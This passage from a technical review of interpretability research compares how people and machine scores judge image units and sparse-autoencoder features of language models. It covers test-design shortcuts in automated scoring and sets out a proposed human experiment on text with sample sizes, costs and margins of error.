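The first bracket is how much more the right answer resembles the strong references than the weak ones, and the second bracket is the same quantity for the wrong answer. If $D$ is positive, the method favours the right answer, with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha D}}$$

A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. The researchers fitted only one number to human data, $\alpha$, which sets how confident the method is, and they used 5% of the units to fit it.

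The formula doesn't represent what the unit responds to. Half of its terms concern the weakly activating references, so it can also succeed by ruling out wrong answers, as people sometimes do.

For individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. That is close to the best possible result, because each unit's human score averages only about 30 answers. The researchers estimate that chance variation in those answers would limit even a perfect prediction to about 0.82. To see what a correlation $r$ means in practice, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves. The probability that people and the machine put two random units in the same order is then

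$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

or about 80% when $r = 0.80$.

The correlation for averages over whole networks was 0.98, calculated across 14 conditions because two of the nine networks appear in several settings. The networks hardly differed in the human study, so much of the correlation probably comes from some settings being harder than others.

The researchers also made predictions before collecting new human data. In each of two networks, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. They then recruited 236 people, who did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units. The correlation was 0.85, although choosing units from the extremes makes a high correlation more likely.

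The choice of similarity measure matters much more for individual units than for networks. Two older measures, LPIPS and DISTS, had correlations of only about 0.5 and 0.7 with people's scores on individual units, but did as well as DreamSim on network averages. Errors on individual units tend to cancel out in an average, so a machine score can rank networks correctly and still be inaccurate for individual units.

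Zimmermann and colleagues used this score to compare more than 70 million units from 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to score lower. In an exploratory test, features from sparse autoencoders did not score systematically higher than the original units. Colin and colleagues' human study did not include this comparison. Even an untrained network scored above chance, and many of its units seemed to respond to colour. As with the random language models, a high score doesn't show that a unit reflects anything the network has learned.

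### Language models in the intruder task

Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves, then gave language models the same task on the same features. The table shows how closely each model's scores followed the human ones.

| Language model | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.80 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 |

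The smallest model found the intruder 27% of the time, barely above chance, so its scores could hardly separate readable features from unreadable ones. The other four models did about equally well. No model's agreement with the human scores could have reached 1, because those scores rest on so few sets per feature. A rough calculation from the spread of the human scores puts the limit at about 0.9.

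On the 40 features that both researchers judged, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with the first researcher's and 0.69 with the second's, while the two researchers' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. Claude was therefore about as good a substitute for the first researcher as the second researcher was, but apparently a worse substitute for the second. With only 40 features, part of that difference could be chance.

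A high correlation doesn't mean that people and the model are equally accurate. If Claude had scored exactly 20 points below people on every feature, the correlation would still have been perfect. People found most features easier than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose find this encouraging because it suggests that the model wasn't using convoluted patterns that people can't see.

This may not hold for newer models, which are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that notices patterns people miss would score higher but be a worse substitute for human readers. Researchers would need to check each new model against people, even if it does better on the task.

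### When the answer depends on one token

The method that worked for photographs worked badly for text at first. In the 2025 preprint, Paulo and Belrose used a small embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. They compared activating and non-activating queries with two sets of reference excerpts, much as the image score does. The results correlated with human scores at only 0.48, compared with 0.84 for Claude on the same 56 features.

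They suspect that the embedding model gave too little weight to the active token. An image channel's activation is an average over the whole photograph, so comparing whole photographs makes sense. But a text feature may depend on one word, while an embedding summarises the entire excerpt.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that an embedding is the average of the vectors for 32 different tokens, and that the vectors for different tokens are at right angles. Two excerpts that share only the active token then have a similarity of 1/32, or about 0.03. Two excerpts about the same subject might share eight other tokens, which gives a similarity of 8/32, or 0.25, even if the feature is active in only one of them. The method would pick the excerpt with the right subject and the wrong token. Real embedding models are more sophisticated, but they also tend to favor a shared subject over a shared token.

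Highlighting should solve this problem, but only for a reader that can interpret the marks. Paulo and Belrose marked active tokens with pairs of angle brackets, and an off-the-shelf embedding model was probably never trained to interpret them. An image-similarity score would probably have similar trouble with two copies of one photograph that differ only in which part is covered.

For the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Paulo and Belrose switched to an embedding model with 400 million parameters and trained it for the task. They took about 300 features from a different language model and built 100 sets of examples for each. Every set had nine activating and nine non-activating excerpts, plus one query of each kind. Training made activating queries more similar to activating excerpts of the same feature and less similar to other text.

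The table uses three scores from language models to compare the trained and untrained versions. Two of them, fuzzing and detection, start from a written label. In fuzzing, a model judges whether the highlighted tokens in a passage fit the label, while in detection it judges the passage without highlighting.

| Machine score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Embedding model, trained | 0.78 |
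| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Language model in the intruder task | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |
| Embedding model, untrained | 0.42 |

(The intruder score is lower here than Claude's 0.83, probably because it comes from another language model.)

The improvement came from training, since without it the larger embedding model did no better than the small one. The three scores that make good use of the highlighting agree well with people, while the other two agree much less. This fits the idea that the highlighted token carries most of the information.

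Another possible explanation is that the random highlighting in the human task gave some intruders away. If people and machines both relied on that clue, they would do well on the same features whether or not they understood them. The trained embedding model could also have learned such clues. It learned only from features that had already scored above 0.7 on fuzzing and detection, so it may have picked up the biases of those tests.

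### Two checks with other readers

Paulo and Belrose compared machines only with machines. To test their own machine judge, Jin and colleagues recruited three people at a university who had high-school-level English. For each of 30 features, each person read the top excerpts, wrote a one-sentence description of the feature, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same task, except that a separate language model wrote the descriptions.

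GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the human annotators on 97.3% of predictions. But the correlation between its feature scores and theirs averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators.

These two results are compatible because the features hardly differed in difficulty. Each person made 450 predictions, so 2.7% disagreement is about 12 answers. Each answer changes a feature's score by 1/15, or nearly 7 percentage points. GPT-5-mini averaged about 92% on features from these autoencoders, so many features' scores probably differed by only one or two answers, and a dozen disagreements could easily change their order.

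The study also lets us estimate how well people predict activations, although it wasn't designed to. If GPT-5-mini was right 92% of the time on these 30 features and people disagreed with it on 2.7% of answers, then people were right between 89% and 95% of the time. This is encouraging because the annotators had not built the features and had to predict activations on new text.

The passages were probably quite easy, though. In an example Jin and colleagues give, the feature is active on words such as "circular" and "round". Five or six of the 15 passages contain one of these words, and the others are about unrelated things. Someone who always answered "no" would have been right at least 60% of the time.

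*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings instead of predictions. Human annotators and GPT-4o rated the top excerpts of 100 features from 1 to 5, depending on how many examples broke the pattern. They gave the same rating to 91% of the features and differed by one point on another 7%. This close agreement shows that GPT-4o rates coherence much as people do, but not that either is right about what activates the features.

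### A high score without reading the label

A test's design can also produce high machine scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. In each test, a language model saw a label and 25 short excerpts with some tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens fitted the label. Twenty of the excerpts activated the feature.

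Neuronpedia had cut the activating excerpts to 17 tokens around the peak token, which was the ninth, or centre, token in 91.3% of them. The non-activating excerpts were marked elsewhere. Chen tried a rule that ignores both the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked.

Chen scored the rule by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of activating excerpts accepted and the share of non-activating ones rejected, so that guessing gives 0.5. If the centre token is marked in a share $P_+$ of activating excerpts and $P_-$ of non-activating ones, the rule scores

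$$\frac{P_+ + (1 - P_-)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{P_+ - P_-}{2}$$

It scored 0.979, so the gap between $P_+$ and $P_-$ was about 96 percentage points, and the position of the marks revealed almost every answer. The language models averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the software had instead placed the marks in non-activating excerpts at random, the centre rule would have scored 0.880 and would no longer have been clearly better than the language models.

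A second rule, which only counted those marks and ignored where they were, scored 0.969. The non-activating excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 in the activating ones.

None of this shows that the language models used these shortcuts. To test whether they relied on the centre, Chen looked at excerpts where the centre rule gives the wrong answer, but found only 16 for each of three language models. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre was unmarked, and the models correctly accepted nine or ten. In the other five, the centre was marked but the feature was inactive, and the models correctly rejected all of them. This suggests that the models did not rely on the centre, but 16 excerpts are very few, and it remains unclear whether the models used the number of marks.

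The problem persists in EleutherAI's current program, which no longer centres the excerpts by default but always marks the same position in non-activating ones. A rule that answers "yes" when that position is unmarked scores 0.978. Chen proposes giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of a real activating one, much like the fix that worked in the protein study. Any rule that uses only the marks would then score 0.5 on average.

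### Ranking features and predicting people

Machine rankings seem less affected by some of these flaws than the scores themselves. Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, to predict the activation of every token from a feature's label. Over 49 features, the predictions had an average correlation with the real activations of 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred excerpts and 0.331 on longer passages with the peak in a random place. Shuffling the labels reduced the average correlation to 0.013, so the predictions depended on the labels.

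The ranking of the features changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.732 between the two sets of scores. Chen found no evidence that centring had distorted the ranking, but the test covered only one scorer and one autoencoder, so it could have missed a moderate distortion.

Machine scores are therefore well suited to choosing features for a human study. Researchers can score thousands of features, then show people some that look easy, some that look hard and some chosen at random, as Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel did with image units. They can also reasonably compare two autoencoders by their average scores, as long as neither has excerpts that are easier for a machine but not for people.

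Studying people's mistakes requires human participants. A language model might also find patterns in random sentences, as annotators in the BERT study did, but high correlations on other tasks don't show that it would.

People may also learn from earlier sets of excerpts, get tired or start skimming as they work, while a language model starts each set afresh. Someone who judged hundreds of centred excerpts might discover Chen's rule, but a model that sees each excerpt separately could not. Researchers can study some of these effects in image experiments because the human dataset from Zimmermann and colleagues records each participant's confidence and reaction time as well as the choice, whereas the machine interpretability score predicts only the choice.

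Using a machine score as a training target would be riskier than using it to rank finished models. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that developers could train networks that score very well but remain hard for people to understand. A correlation measured on today's networks wouldn't reveal this, so developers would need new human answers for every network they trained that way.

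## Which vision results plausibly carry over to text?

About half of the vision results plausibly carry over to text. It is probably also true for text that examples help readers, that several examples help more than one does, that real examples work better than optimised ones, and that accuracy falls as activations weaken. The results on experts, hand-picked units and causal understanding are doubtful for text. The result on model size is hard to apply to text at all, because the large study behind it tested only ordinary neurons and channels.

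| Vision result | Why it might carry over | Why it might not | Evidence from human readers of text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples beat no examples | Without examples, a reader has almost nothing to go on | Highlighting can give away answers | About 65% on the intruder task (chance 20%), but no group without examples | Likely |
| Natural examples beat synthetic ones | Optimised text is hard to read | It can separate properties that occur together in real text | None | Likely for optimised text, untested for model-written text |
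| Several examples beat one | More excerpts rule out more wrong themes | Excerpts take time to read and may repeat each other | None | Likely |
| Contrast examples help | They show where a unit stops responding | Random text is too different to show this | None | Likely for close contrasts, doubtful for random text |
| Experts do no better than lay people | The task rewards spotting a resemblance | Text can require knowledge of a subject or language | Three people with high-school-level English did well on fairly easy passages | Doubtful |
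| Hand-picked units are little easier than random ones | Random features might be easy too | Text features vary widely in difficulty | A third scored above 80%, one in seven below 30% | Doubtful |
| Accuracy falls when queries are less extreme | Weak activations fit the theme less well | A weakly active feature still differs from an inactive one | Up to 20% lower on weak activations | Likely |
| Examples give little causal understanding | Highlighting marks a place, not a cause | Many features depend on one visible word | None | Doubtful |
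| Larger models are no easier to read | Nine image networks showed no trend | The networks' neurons may have hidden one | Ratings of neurons only | Untested |

### More excerpts and closer contrasts

The first result is the most likely to carry over to text. Without examples of what activates the feature, a reader choosing between a passage about gardening and one about tax can only guess. Misleading excerpts would usually lower a reader's accuracy to chance, but not below it.

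The case for showing several excerpts is also good. Suppose one excerpt has 20 properties that might explain the activation, and only one of them does. If each of the other 19 appears in any further excerpt 30% of the time, the expected number of wrong explanations that fit all $n$ excerpts is

$$19 \times 0.3^{\,n-1}$$

That is 19 for one excerpt, 1.7 for three and 0.15 for five. But a wrong explanation that fits 90% of the excerpts because they all come from medical journals would have a 43% chance of surviving nine excerpts. A reader may therefore learn more from a few excerpts of different kinds of writing than from twenty of the same kind.

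It is harder to judge whether the benefit of contrast examples carries over to text, because part of that benefit in the image experiments came from letting people answer by elimination. If all the strongly activating photographs show one kind of animal and none of the weakly activating ones do, a participant can choose by animal. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* by looking for weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones.

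With these closer contrasts, people scored 76.2% on neurons, compared with 78.8% in the ordinary version of the task. On "dictionary elements", which are learned combinations of neurons, they scored 85.1%, compared with 83.5%. Removing the shortcut therefore lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all, although when the researchers inspected the trials, what they saw suggested that they had removed it only partly.

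Contrasting examples that closely resemble the top-activating ones should also help people who read text. Random passages seldom show a reader that a theme is too broad, so adding them to a dashboard may not bring the benefit seen with weakly activating photographs.

### What optimised text looks like

A program makes a synthetic image by repeatedly changing every pixel slightly in whichever direction raises the unit's activation. It can't change text in such small steps, because there is no word halfway between "green" and "red".

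Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around this by letting each position in a sentence hold a mixture of tokens. The weights of the mixture were

$$\text{softmax}(z/T)$$

where $z$ holds a score for each token and $T$ is a "temperature". At a high temperature, many tokens share the weight. As the program lowered the temperature, the weight concentrated on one token, which became the word at that position.

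The program started from sentences that already activated a neuron strongly, so it should have been able to improve on them. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but the sentence quickly turned into gibberish. In many other runs, the program never got back to its starting activation.

The researchers found two likely reasons. The program sometimes discarded a good token early, while it was still part of a mixture. In one case it discarded "hands", the word that would have activated the neuron most. Also, words with similar representations didn't always produce similar activations. One neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the most similar representations, so nothing guided the program towards "for".

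Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, had more success by searching among real tokens. Their program looks for a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that maximises

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i H_i$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation, $H_i$ measures how poorly a language model's $i$-th prediction matches the actual next token, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to fluency. The program keeps eight prompts, each with its own $\lambda$. In each round it makes 32 variants of every prompt by swapping single tokens, then keeps the best prompt for each $\lambda$.

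One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds strongly to phrases that introduce an example. The program's optimised prompts showed that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and the Spanish word "ejemplo", and even more strongly to several such phrases together, as in "i.e. for example". Optimised prompts about as fluent as ordinary text activated the neuron more than the most strongly activating excerpts from 500 million tokens did.

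This helps researchers probe a neuron, but the prompts are often poor explanations. For six other neurons, Thompson and colleagues printed the most strongly activating prompt that was still reasonably fluent. One was "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", from which a reader could probably predict little.

Optimised text can also lose its advantage in activation strength when it has to be fluent. For random directions in Pythia-12B, the program found stronger activations than a search through 100 million tokens of real text when its prompts could be gibberish. With a limit on how unnatural the prompts could be, the real text produced slightly stronger activations.

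*ContextBench* extended the method to sparse features and improved its fluency, partly by using a language model to suggest changes. Text from methods that use the model's internals was still not fluent enough. People's fluency ratings had a 0.94 correlation with the automatic measure, so readers notice the problem.

There is still a good case for optimised text, because it might separate properties that occur together in a corpus. *ADAPT* (2026), a newer method tested on features of Gemma 2 2B, aims to do this. If every excerpt about a subject is in French, a reader can't tell whether the feature responds to the subject or to French. An optimised prompt doesn't have to come from that corpus, so it might show which one matters.

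People predicted activations better from photographs than from synthetic images, even though supporters of synthetic images had expected them to help. In text, real excerpts will probably also work better than optimised prompts, perhaps by a wider margin, because people can take in a strange image at a glance but have to read a strange sentence word by word. Optimised prompts are probably best used alongside real excerpts, much as some image experiments combined synthetic images with photographs.

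### Text written by a language model

Passages written by a language model are also synthetic, but they tend to fail in the opposite way from optimised images. An optimised image may look unnatural, but it normally activates the unit strongly because the program that makes it measures the activation after every change. A language model writing from a label or a set of excerpts doesn't measure activation, so its passages read well but may not activate the feature at all.

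*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of poor labels. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but passages written from that label produced zero activation. Passages written from a better label, which named the programming language Dart and specific items such as "package:flutter", activated the feature strongly. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles, and passages full of ordinary verbs did not activate it.

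A reader who saw only the failed passages would find them coherent. They would all be about web development, because the language model had been told to write about it. The reader would learn the model's guess about the feature but nothing about the feature itself.

Researchers can run each passage through the original model and discard those that don't activate the feature. This solves the first problem but not the second, because the remaining passages still show only the uses the writer thought of. They are useful for checking an idea, but less useful for discovering that it is too narrow.

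The discarded passages, which failed to activate the feature, may be more valuable than the ones kept. Tian and colleagues asked people to judge such passages, and most of the passages looked just like real excerpts. They are therefore very close contrasts, which are otherwise hard to find. A dashboard could show a few next to the top excerpts, with a note that the feature did not activate on them.

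Model-written passages might teach readers better than real text does, because a language model can write two sentences that differ in only one respect. The vision result gives little reason to doubt this, since it concerned images that activated a unit strongly and looked odd, and a checked passage from a language model need not look odd.

### Two kinds of expertise

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* found no significant difference in performance between experts, who knew about image networks, and non-experts, although the researchers had expected the experts to do better. This probably carries over to text, because knowing how a sparse autoencoder works doesn't help much with deciding which of two passages resembles a set of excerpts.

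The image experiments hardly tested the effect of subject knowledge, because almost everyone can recognise a dog or a wheel. But if a text feature responds to Dart code, someone who can't program would probably describe its excerpts as "computer code", while a Dart programmer might notice that they all use the same library.

Whether this affects accuracy depends on what the readers have to tell apart. Both people could tell Dart code from a recipe, but only the programmer would have a good chance of telling it from similar-looking Java code, unless a string such as "package:flutter" appeared in both the excerpts and the query. A lay reader can match strings without understanding them, so tasks with easy contrasts will make subject knowledge look less important than it is.

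Foreign languages can mislead readers in another way. The neuron that responds to both "example" and "ejemplo" has one fairly clear meaning, which a reader can see only by knowing or guessing the Spanish word. "Ejemplo" is easy to guess, but if the second word were in a language and script the reader didn't know, the neuron would seem to have two unrelated meanings.

The existing text studies don't settle how much readers' knowledge matters. Early versions of the word-intruder task required too much knowledge. Three people with high-school-level English later predicted activations well, but the passages were fairly easy and there were no specialists for comparison.

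An average could also hide a serious problem. Suppose 20% of features require knowledge that lay readers lack. If lay readers guess on those features and everyone is otherwise right 90% of the time, the averages are 90% for specialists and

$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.82$$

for lay readers. An experiment with ten experts and thirteen lay people, like the one with images, could easily miss this gap of 8 points. On the features that need the knowledge, the gap would be 40 points.

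### Hand-picked features and weaker activations

Hand-picked image units were only slightly easier than random ones, but people were already right about 92% of the time on the random ones, so hand-picking could add at most 8 points. It could raise scores much more on text. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, the average score was about 65%, and a third of the features scored above 80%. Showing only features from that third would make the method look at least 15 points better than it is.

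Authors choose features because their pages look clear, which isn't the same as choosing those with the highest accuracy. Dashboard visitors rarely see a random sample either, since they usually search for a concept and open the features whose labels match it. In the largest vision study of sparse features, Colin and colleagues also didn't sample at random, but chose the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction on each of 559 photographs.

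The decline with weaker activations is more likely to carry over. For example, Kerrigan and colleagues found a feature in a news classifier that activates most strongly on words such as "bombs" and "weapons" in passages about nuclear weapons. In a weaker range, it activates on "troops" in a passage about Afghanistan and Iraq, "threat" in one about Pakistan, and "states" in one about a plan for autonomous regions. Someone who had read only the top excerpts would probably judge that none of these three passages activates the feature.

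An image unit may activate to some extent for both a middling photograph and a slightly weaker one, but a sparse feature is exactly zero on most text, so even a weak activation is a clear difference. This advantage of sparse features may explain why readers still did well above chance on weak activations in the intruder task.

But those readers saw other weak activations in the same set, while dashboard visitors usually start from the strongest ones. The fall could be much larger than 20% for them, so the direction of the vision result is more likely to carry over to text than its size.

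### Replacing words instead of covering patches

In the covered-photograph experiment, examples helped people only a little in predicting which change would reduce a unit's activation more. A text version could replace a different word in each of two copies of a passage and ask readers in which copy the feature stayed more active.

For many features, it should be easy to predict which word's replacement will change the activation more. If every excerpt highlights "stop", replacing "stop" will almost certainly change it more than replacing another word in the sentence. *Tokenized SAEs* found that a single token was enough to activate 76% of features. If readers were right 95% of the time on those features and 60% on the rest, their average would be about 87%, far above the 66% to 68% in the image experiment.

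We could infer little from that average about how well people read the harder features. When an earlier, unhighlighted word causes the activation, the highlighting points to the wrong place, and a reader who trusts it could do worse than someone who guesses. The image experiment had no misleading cue of this kind.

Thompson and colleagues used a display that would help. For each word in a prompt, their program tries 32 replacements and records the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the exact word matters. In their three examples, a neuron in layer 2 depended on the last few tokens, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 depended more on earlier ones.

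Three neurons can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that ordinary highlighting is a better guide in early layers. The vision result may therefore carry over to features that depend on context but not to those that depend on one word. If an experiment averaged over both kinds, its result would depend mostly on the proportion of each.

### Is it the medium or the kind of unit?

Most of the vision results come from neurons and channels, while language-model dashboards mainly show sparse features. If people do better with one than the other, the cause could be the medium (images or text), the kind of unit, or both. The table shows what researchers have measured with human participants in each case. The image scores are for strongly activating photographs.

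| | Neurons or channels | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Forced choice, 76% to 92% | Forced choice, 82% to 85% |
| Text | Ratings | Ratings, and about 65% on the intruder task |

Comparing channels in images with features in text changes both the medium and the kind of unit, and usually the task as well. To measure the effect of the kind of unit alone, an experiment has to keep the medium the same. Colin and colleagues did this for images in their 2024 experiments, with 481 participants and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16.

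For each neuron, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's activations on those photographs as combinations of ten directions. They picked the direction that was most often the strongest and ran the same forced choice on it as on the neuron.

| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary elements | Gap after correcting for guessing |
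|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary contrasts | 78.8% | 83.5% | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, closer contrasts | 76.2% | 85.1% | 0.18 |
| VGG16, closer contrasts | 77.1% | 81.5% | 0.09 |

People found the learned directions easier and scored higher on them in deeper layers. The researchers didn't use sparse autoencoders, though. Each set of ten directions had to account for only 300 photographs that already had something in common, which is far easier than accounting for everything a layer does.

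Other comparisons mostly agree. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), sparse-autoencoder directions scored higher than neurons on an automatic measure of interpretability, but directions from K-means, a simple clustering method, scored higher still. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, were easier to interpret than neurons in the image network AlexNet.

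Principal components aren't designed to be sparse, so if they also beat neurons, the reason may be that neurons are an unusually poor choice, not that sparse autoencoders are an unusually good one. Sparse features also had no systematic advantage on the later machine score for image units, which is further evidence against a large benefit from sparsity itself.

For text, existing comparisons of features and neurons rely on ratings and automatic scores. *Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 100 random features of Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found the features significantly more interpretable on average. Most features were also distinct from individual neurons. For 82% of the features examined, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Earlier ratings of smaller models also favoured features.

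Learned directions therefore seem to have an advantage in both media. If people did worse on text features than on image channels in the same task, the medium would be the most likely explanation, since the kind of unit should have helped them. If they did equally well, the result would be harder to interpret, because the better units could be making up for text being harder to read.

The confound matters most for the result on model size. Zimmermann and colleagues found that larger image networks were no easier to read, but they tested only individual units. In the 2024 experiments, ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about equally readable when people judged neurons, but ResNet-50 was more readable when they judged dictionary elements (85.1% to 81.5%). If larger networks mix more meanings into each neuron, this could similarly have hidden a benefit from size.

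How a model is trained may matter more than its size. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compared the image model DINOv2 with a version that researchers had adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. The adjusted version was significantly easier to interpret than both DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3.

With language models, the size of the autoencoder is a further complication. A larger autoencoder can find more specific features, but its features also tend to miss more of the text they seem to describe. The human scores on the intruder task are for features from a language model with 135 million parameters, while Neuronpedia has dashboards for one with 27 billion, 200 times as many.

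## What experiments on language models would settle the matter?

A text version of the forced choice between two photographs would settle most of the question. People would read nine of a feature's top excerpts, then see two new passages with one token marked in each, and choose the marked token on which the feature is more active. With 100 features and 30 answers per feature, one condition would need about 75 people and 55 hours of reading. Follow-up experiments would test whether people can predict the effect of an edit, how best to cut and shade excerpts, and whether top excerpts are the right ones to show.

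### Two passages with one marked token each

The study of nine image networks by Zimmermann and colleagues is a good template. They ranked each unit's photographs, reserved the top ones as references, and took the strongly activating queries from just below them. A text study with ten trials per feature would reserve the top 90 excerpts, divide them by rank into nine groups of ten, and use one excerpt from each group in every trial, so that all ten sets of references cover the same range of activations. Three people would answer each trial, giving 30 answers per feature.

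The features should be a random sample from one autoencoder, and the text sample should be large. In 100 million tokens, even a feature active on one token in 100,000 has about 1,000 activations to draw from.

Participants would see only strongly activating references, with the usual shading, so that they couldn't answer by exclusion. The instructions should mention that text after a mark can't affect the activation at that mark, since researchers who use dashboards know this and newcomers don't.

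In each pair, the feature is active on one marked token and off on the other. The references always come from the top of the feature's activations, while the activating query comes from just below the references, from around the median, or from the weakest tenth. These levels have to be set from the active tokens alone. Zimmermann and colleagues set theirs by percentiles of all photographs, but this would not work for text. Feature 5621, for example, is active on only 0.421% of tokens, so its activation at the 99th percentile of all tokens is zero.

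Online participants scored about 80% with extreme photographs. A similar score on the strongest text queries would be evidence that the vision results transfer to text, while a score below 70% would be evidence against it. The comparison would be fairer if the same people also judged photographs in the same layout, without weakly activating references. This would add little work, because Zimmermann and colleagues released the images for 767 units, and each trial takes about 12 seconds, judging by their pay rate.

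The image result on weaker activations carries over to text if accuracy falls by at least 10 points between the strongest and the weakest queries. A fall of less than 5 points would be evidence against this. However, text may show a smaller fall simply because the inactive query stays at zero here, whereas the image study moved both queries towards the middle of the range. Adding pairs in which the feature is active on both tokens, but at different strengths, would match the image test more closely.

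### What the two queries must share

Each match between the queries removes a way of choosing correctly without understanding the feature.

| What the two queries share | Shortcut it removes |
|---|---|
| Position of the marked token | Choosing the passage with a mark at its centre, where the peak often is |
| Number of marks (one each) | Choosing the passage with more marks, or with fewer |
| The marked token itself | Looking for the marked word in the references and ignoring the rest |
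| Length (32 tokens) | Choosing the passage that is closer in length to the references |

If each query has one mark, at the same position in both, no rule based only on the marks can score above 50%. Chen proposed this kind of matching but did not build any examples with it. The shared position should still vary from trial to trial, preferably within the second half of the window, so that at least 16 tokens come before the mark.

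The most important control is to use the same marked token in every answer option. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* inserted features' most activating tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this raised the activation at least weakly in 45% to 90% of the features that had seemed to detect reasoning. Without matched tokens, a participant could therefore do well by checking which marked word appears in the references.

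Some features are active on every occurrence of a word such as "stop", so there is no inactive occurrence to pair with an active one. Where possible, half of a feature's ten pairs could share the marked token and the other half could have different ones. Features without same-word pairs would get only different-word pairs, and the researchers would report how many such features there are. If people score 90% on different-word pairs and 55% on same-word pairs, they are mostly matching words.

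If the corpus has no close contrast, a language model can write one. *SAEExplainer* generated several labels for each feature and deliberately kept plausible labels whose passages failed to activate the feature. Such a passage could serve as the inactive query. The activating query should still be real text, because model-written passages can activate a feature unnaturally strongly. A feature for the programming language Dart had a recorded maximum activation of 80.6 but reached 135.5 on a model-written passage containing several Dart terms.

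Language models usually receive a special token at the start of a text, and an autoencoder trained with this token can produce badly wrong activations without it. When Chen recomputed activations on Neuronpedia's excerpts, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without the start token and 0.98 with it. Researchers should therefore compute activations on the full passage, including the start token, and cut the window afterwards. They should also run the model on each window alone and separately analyse the queries where the feature switches off, since those windows don't contain enough text to show the answer.

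Finally, no query should come from the same document as a reference or be a near-copy of one. Chen found such overlap in EleutherAI's current program, where 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature were also used to write its label.

### Reading time and margins of error

A trial with nine references and two queries, each 32 tokens long, has 352 tokens, or about 260 words. At 240 words a minute, one trial takes 66 seconds to read and 40 trials take about 45 minutes, not counting instructions, practice or breaks. This estimate holds only if people read everything once at normal speed, which they probably won't. Zimmermann and colleagues kept their sessions short because bored or frustrated participants may start to guess, and their whole session took about 11 minutes. Splitting the 40 text trials into two sessions of 20 would be safer.

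A forced choice is quicker than asking people to predict activations point by point. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants looked at five top images for a unit of an image autoencoder, described what it responded to, and then rated 16 patches in each of ten new images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for two units.

Suppose that people are right 80% of the time on a feature with 30 independent answers. The 95% margin of error for that feature is

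$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.14$$

or 14 percentage points either way. This is too wide to rank individual features with much confidence. The average over 100 features is far more precise. If features differ in difficulty with a standard deviation of 15 points, its margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2/30}{100}} \approx 0.033$$

or about 3 points. The 15 points come from a pilot for the image study, and text features may vary more. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 4. Both formulas also assume that the features are a random sample and that participants are equally able. Three people who see the same trial are not fully independent either, so the true margins will be somewhat wider.

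Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of features, so adding features helps more than collecting more answers per feature. Doubling the answers per feature would reduce the margin from 3.3 points to 3.1, while doubling the number of features would reduce it to 2.3 with the same total number of answers.

The margin of error for a difference between two conditions is about 4.6 points if they use different features, and could be as low as 2 if they use the same ones. Thresholds of 5 and 10 points are therefore sensible. An observed difference of 10 points is clearly more than chance, one below 5 makes a true difference of 10 unlikely, and anything in between leaves the question open. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose 10 points as the smallest difference between models that they considered practically relevant.

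Each condition needs 3,000 answers, or 75 people completing 40 trials each. At $15 an hour, the image study's target rate, 55 hours of their work would cost $825. The three activation levels and the five control conditions below would cost about $6,000 before fees and practice time.

Showing the same references for several pairs would save time. Four pairs with one set of references take 102 seconds to read, or about 26 seconds per answer instead of 66. But one person's answers about the same feature tend to be right or wrong together. If their correlation is 0.1, the 30 answers give as much information as $30/(1 + 3 \times 0.1)$, or about 23, independent ones, so the time saved still outweighs the information lost. Participants should then get no feedback between pairs, or they will learn about the feature from the queries.

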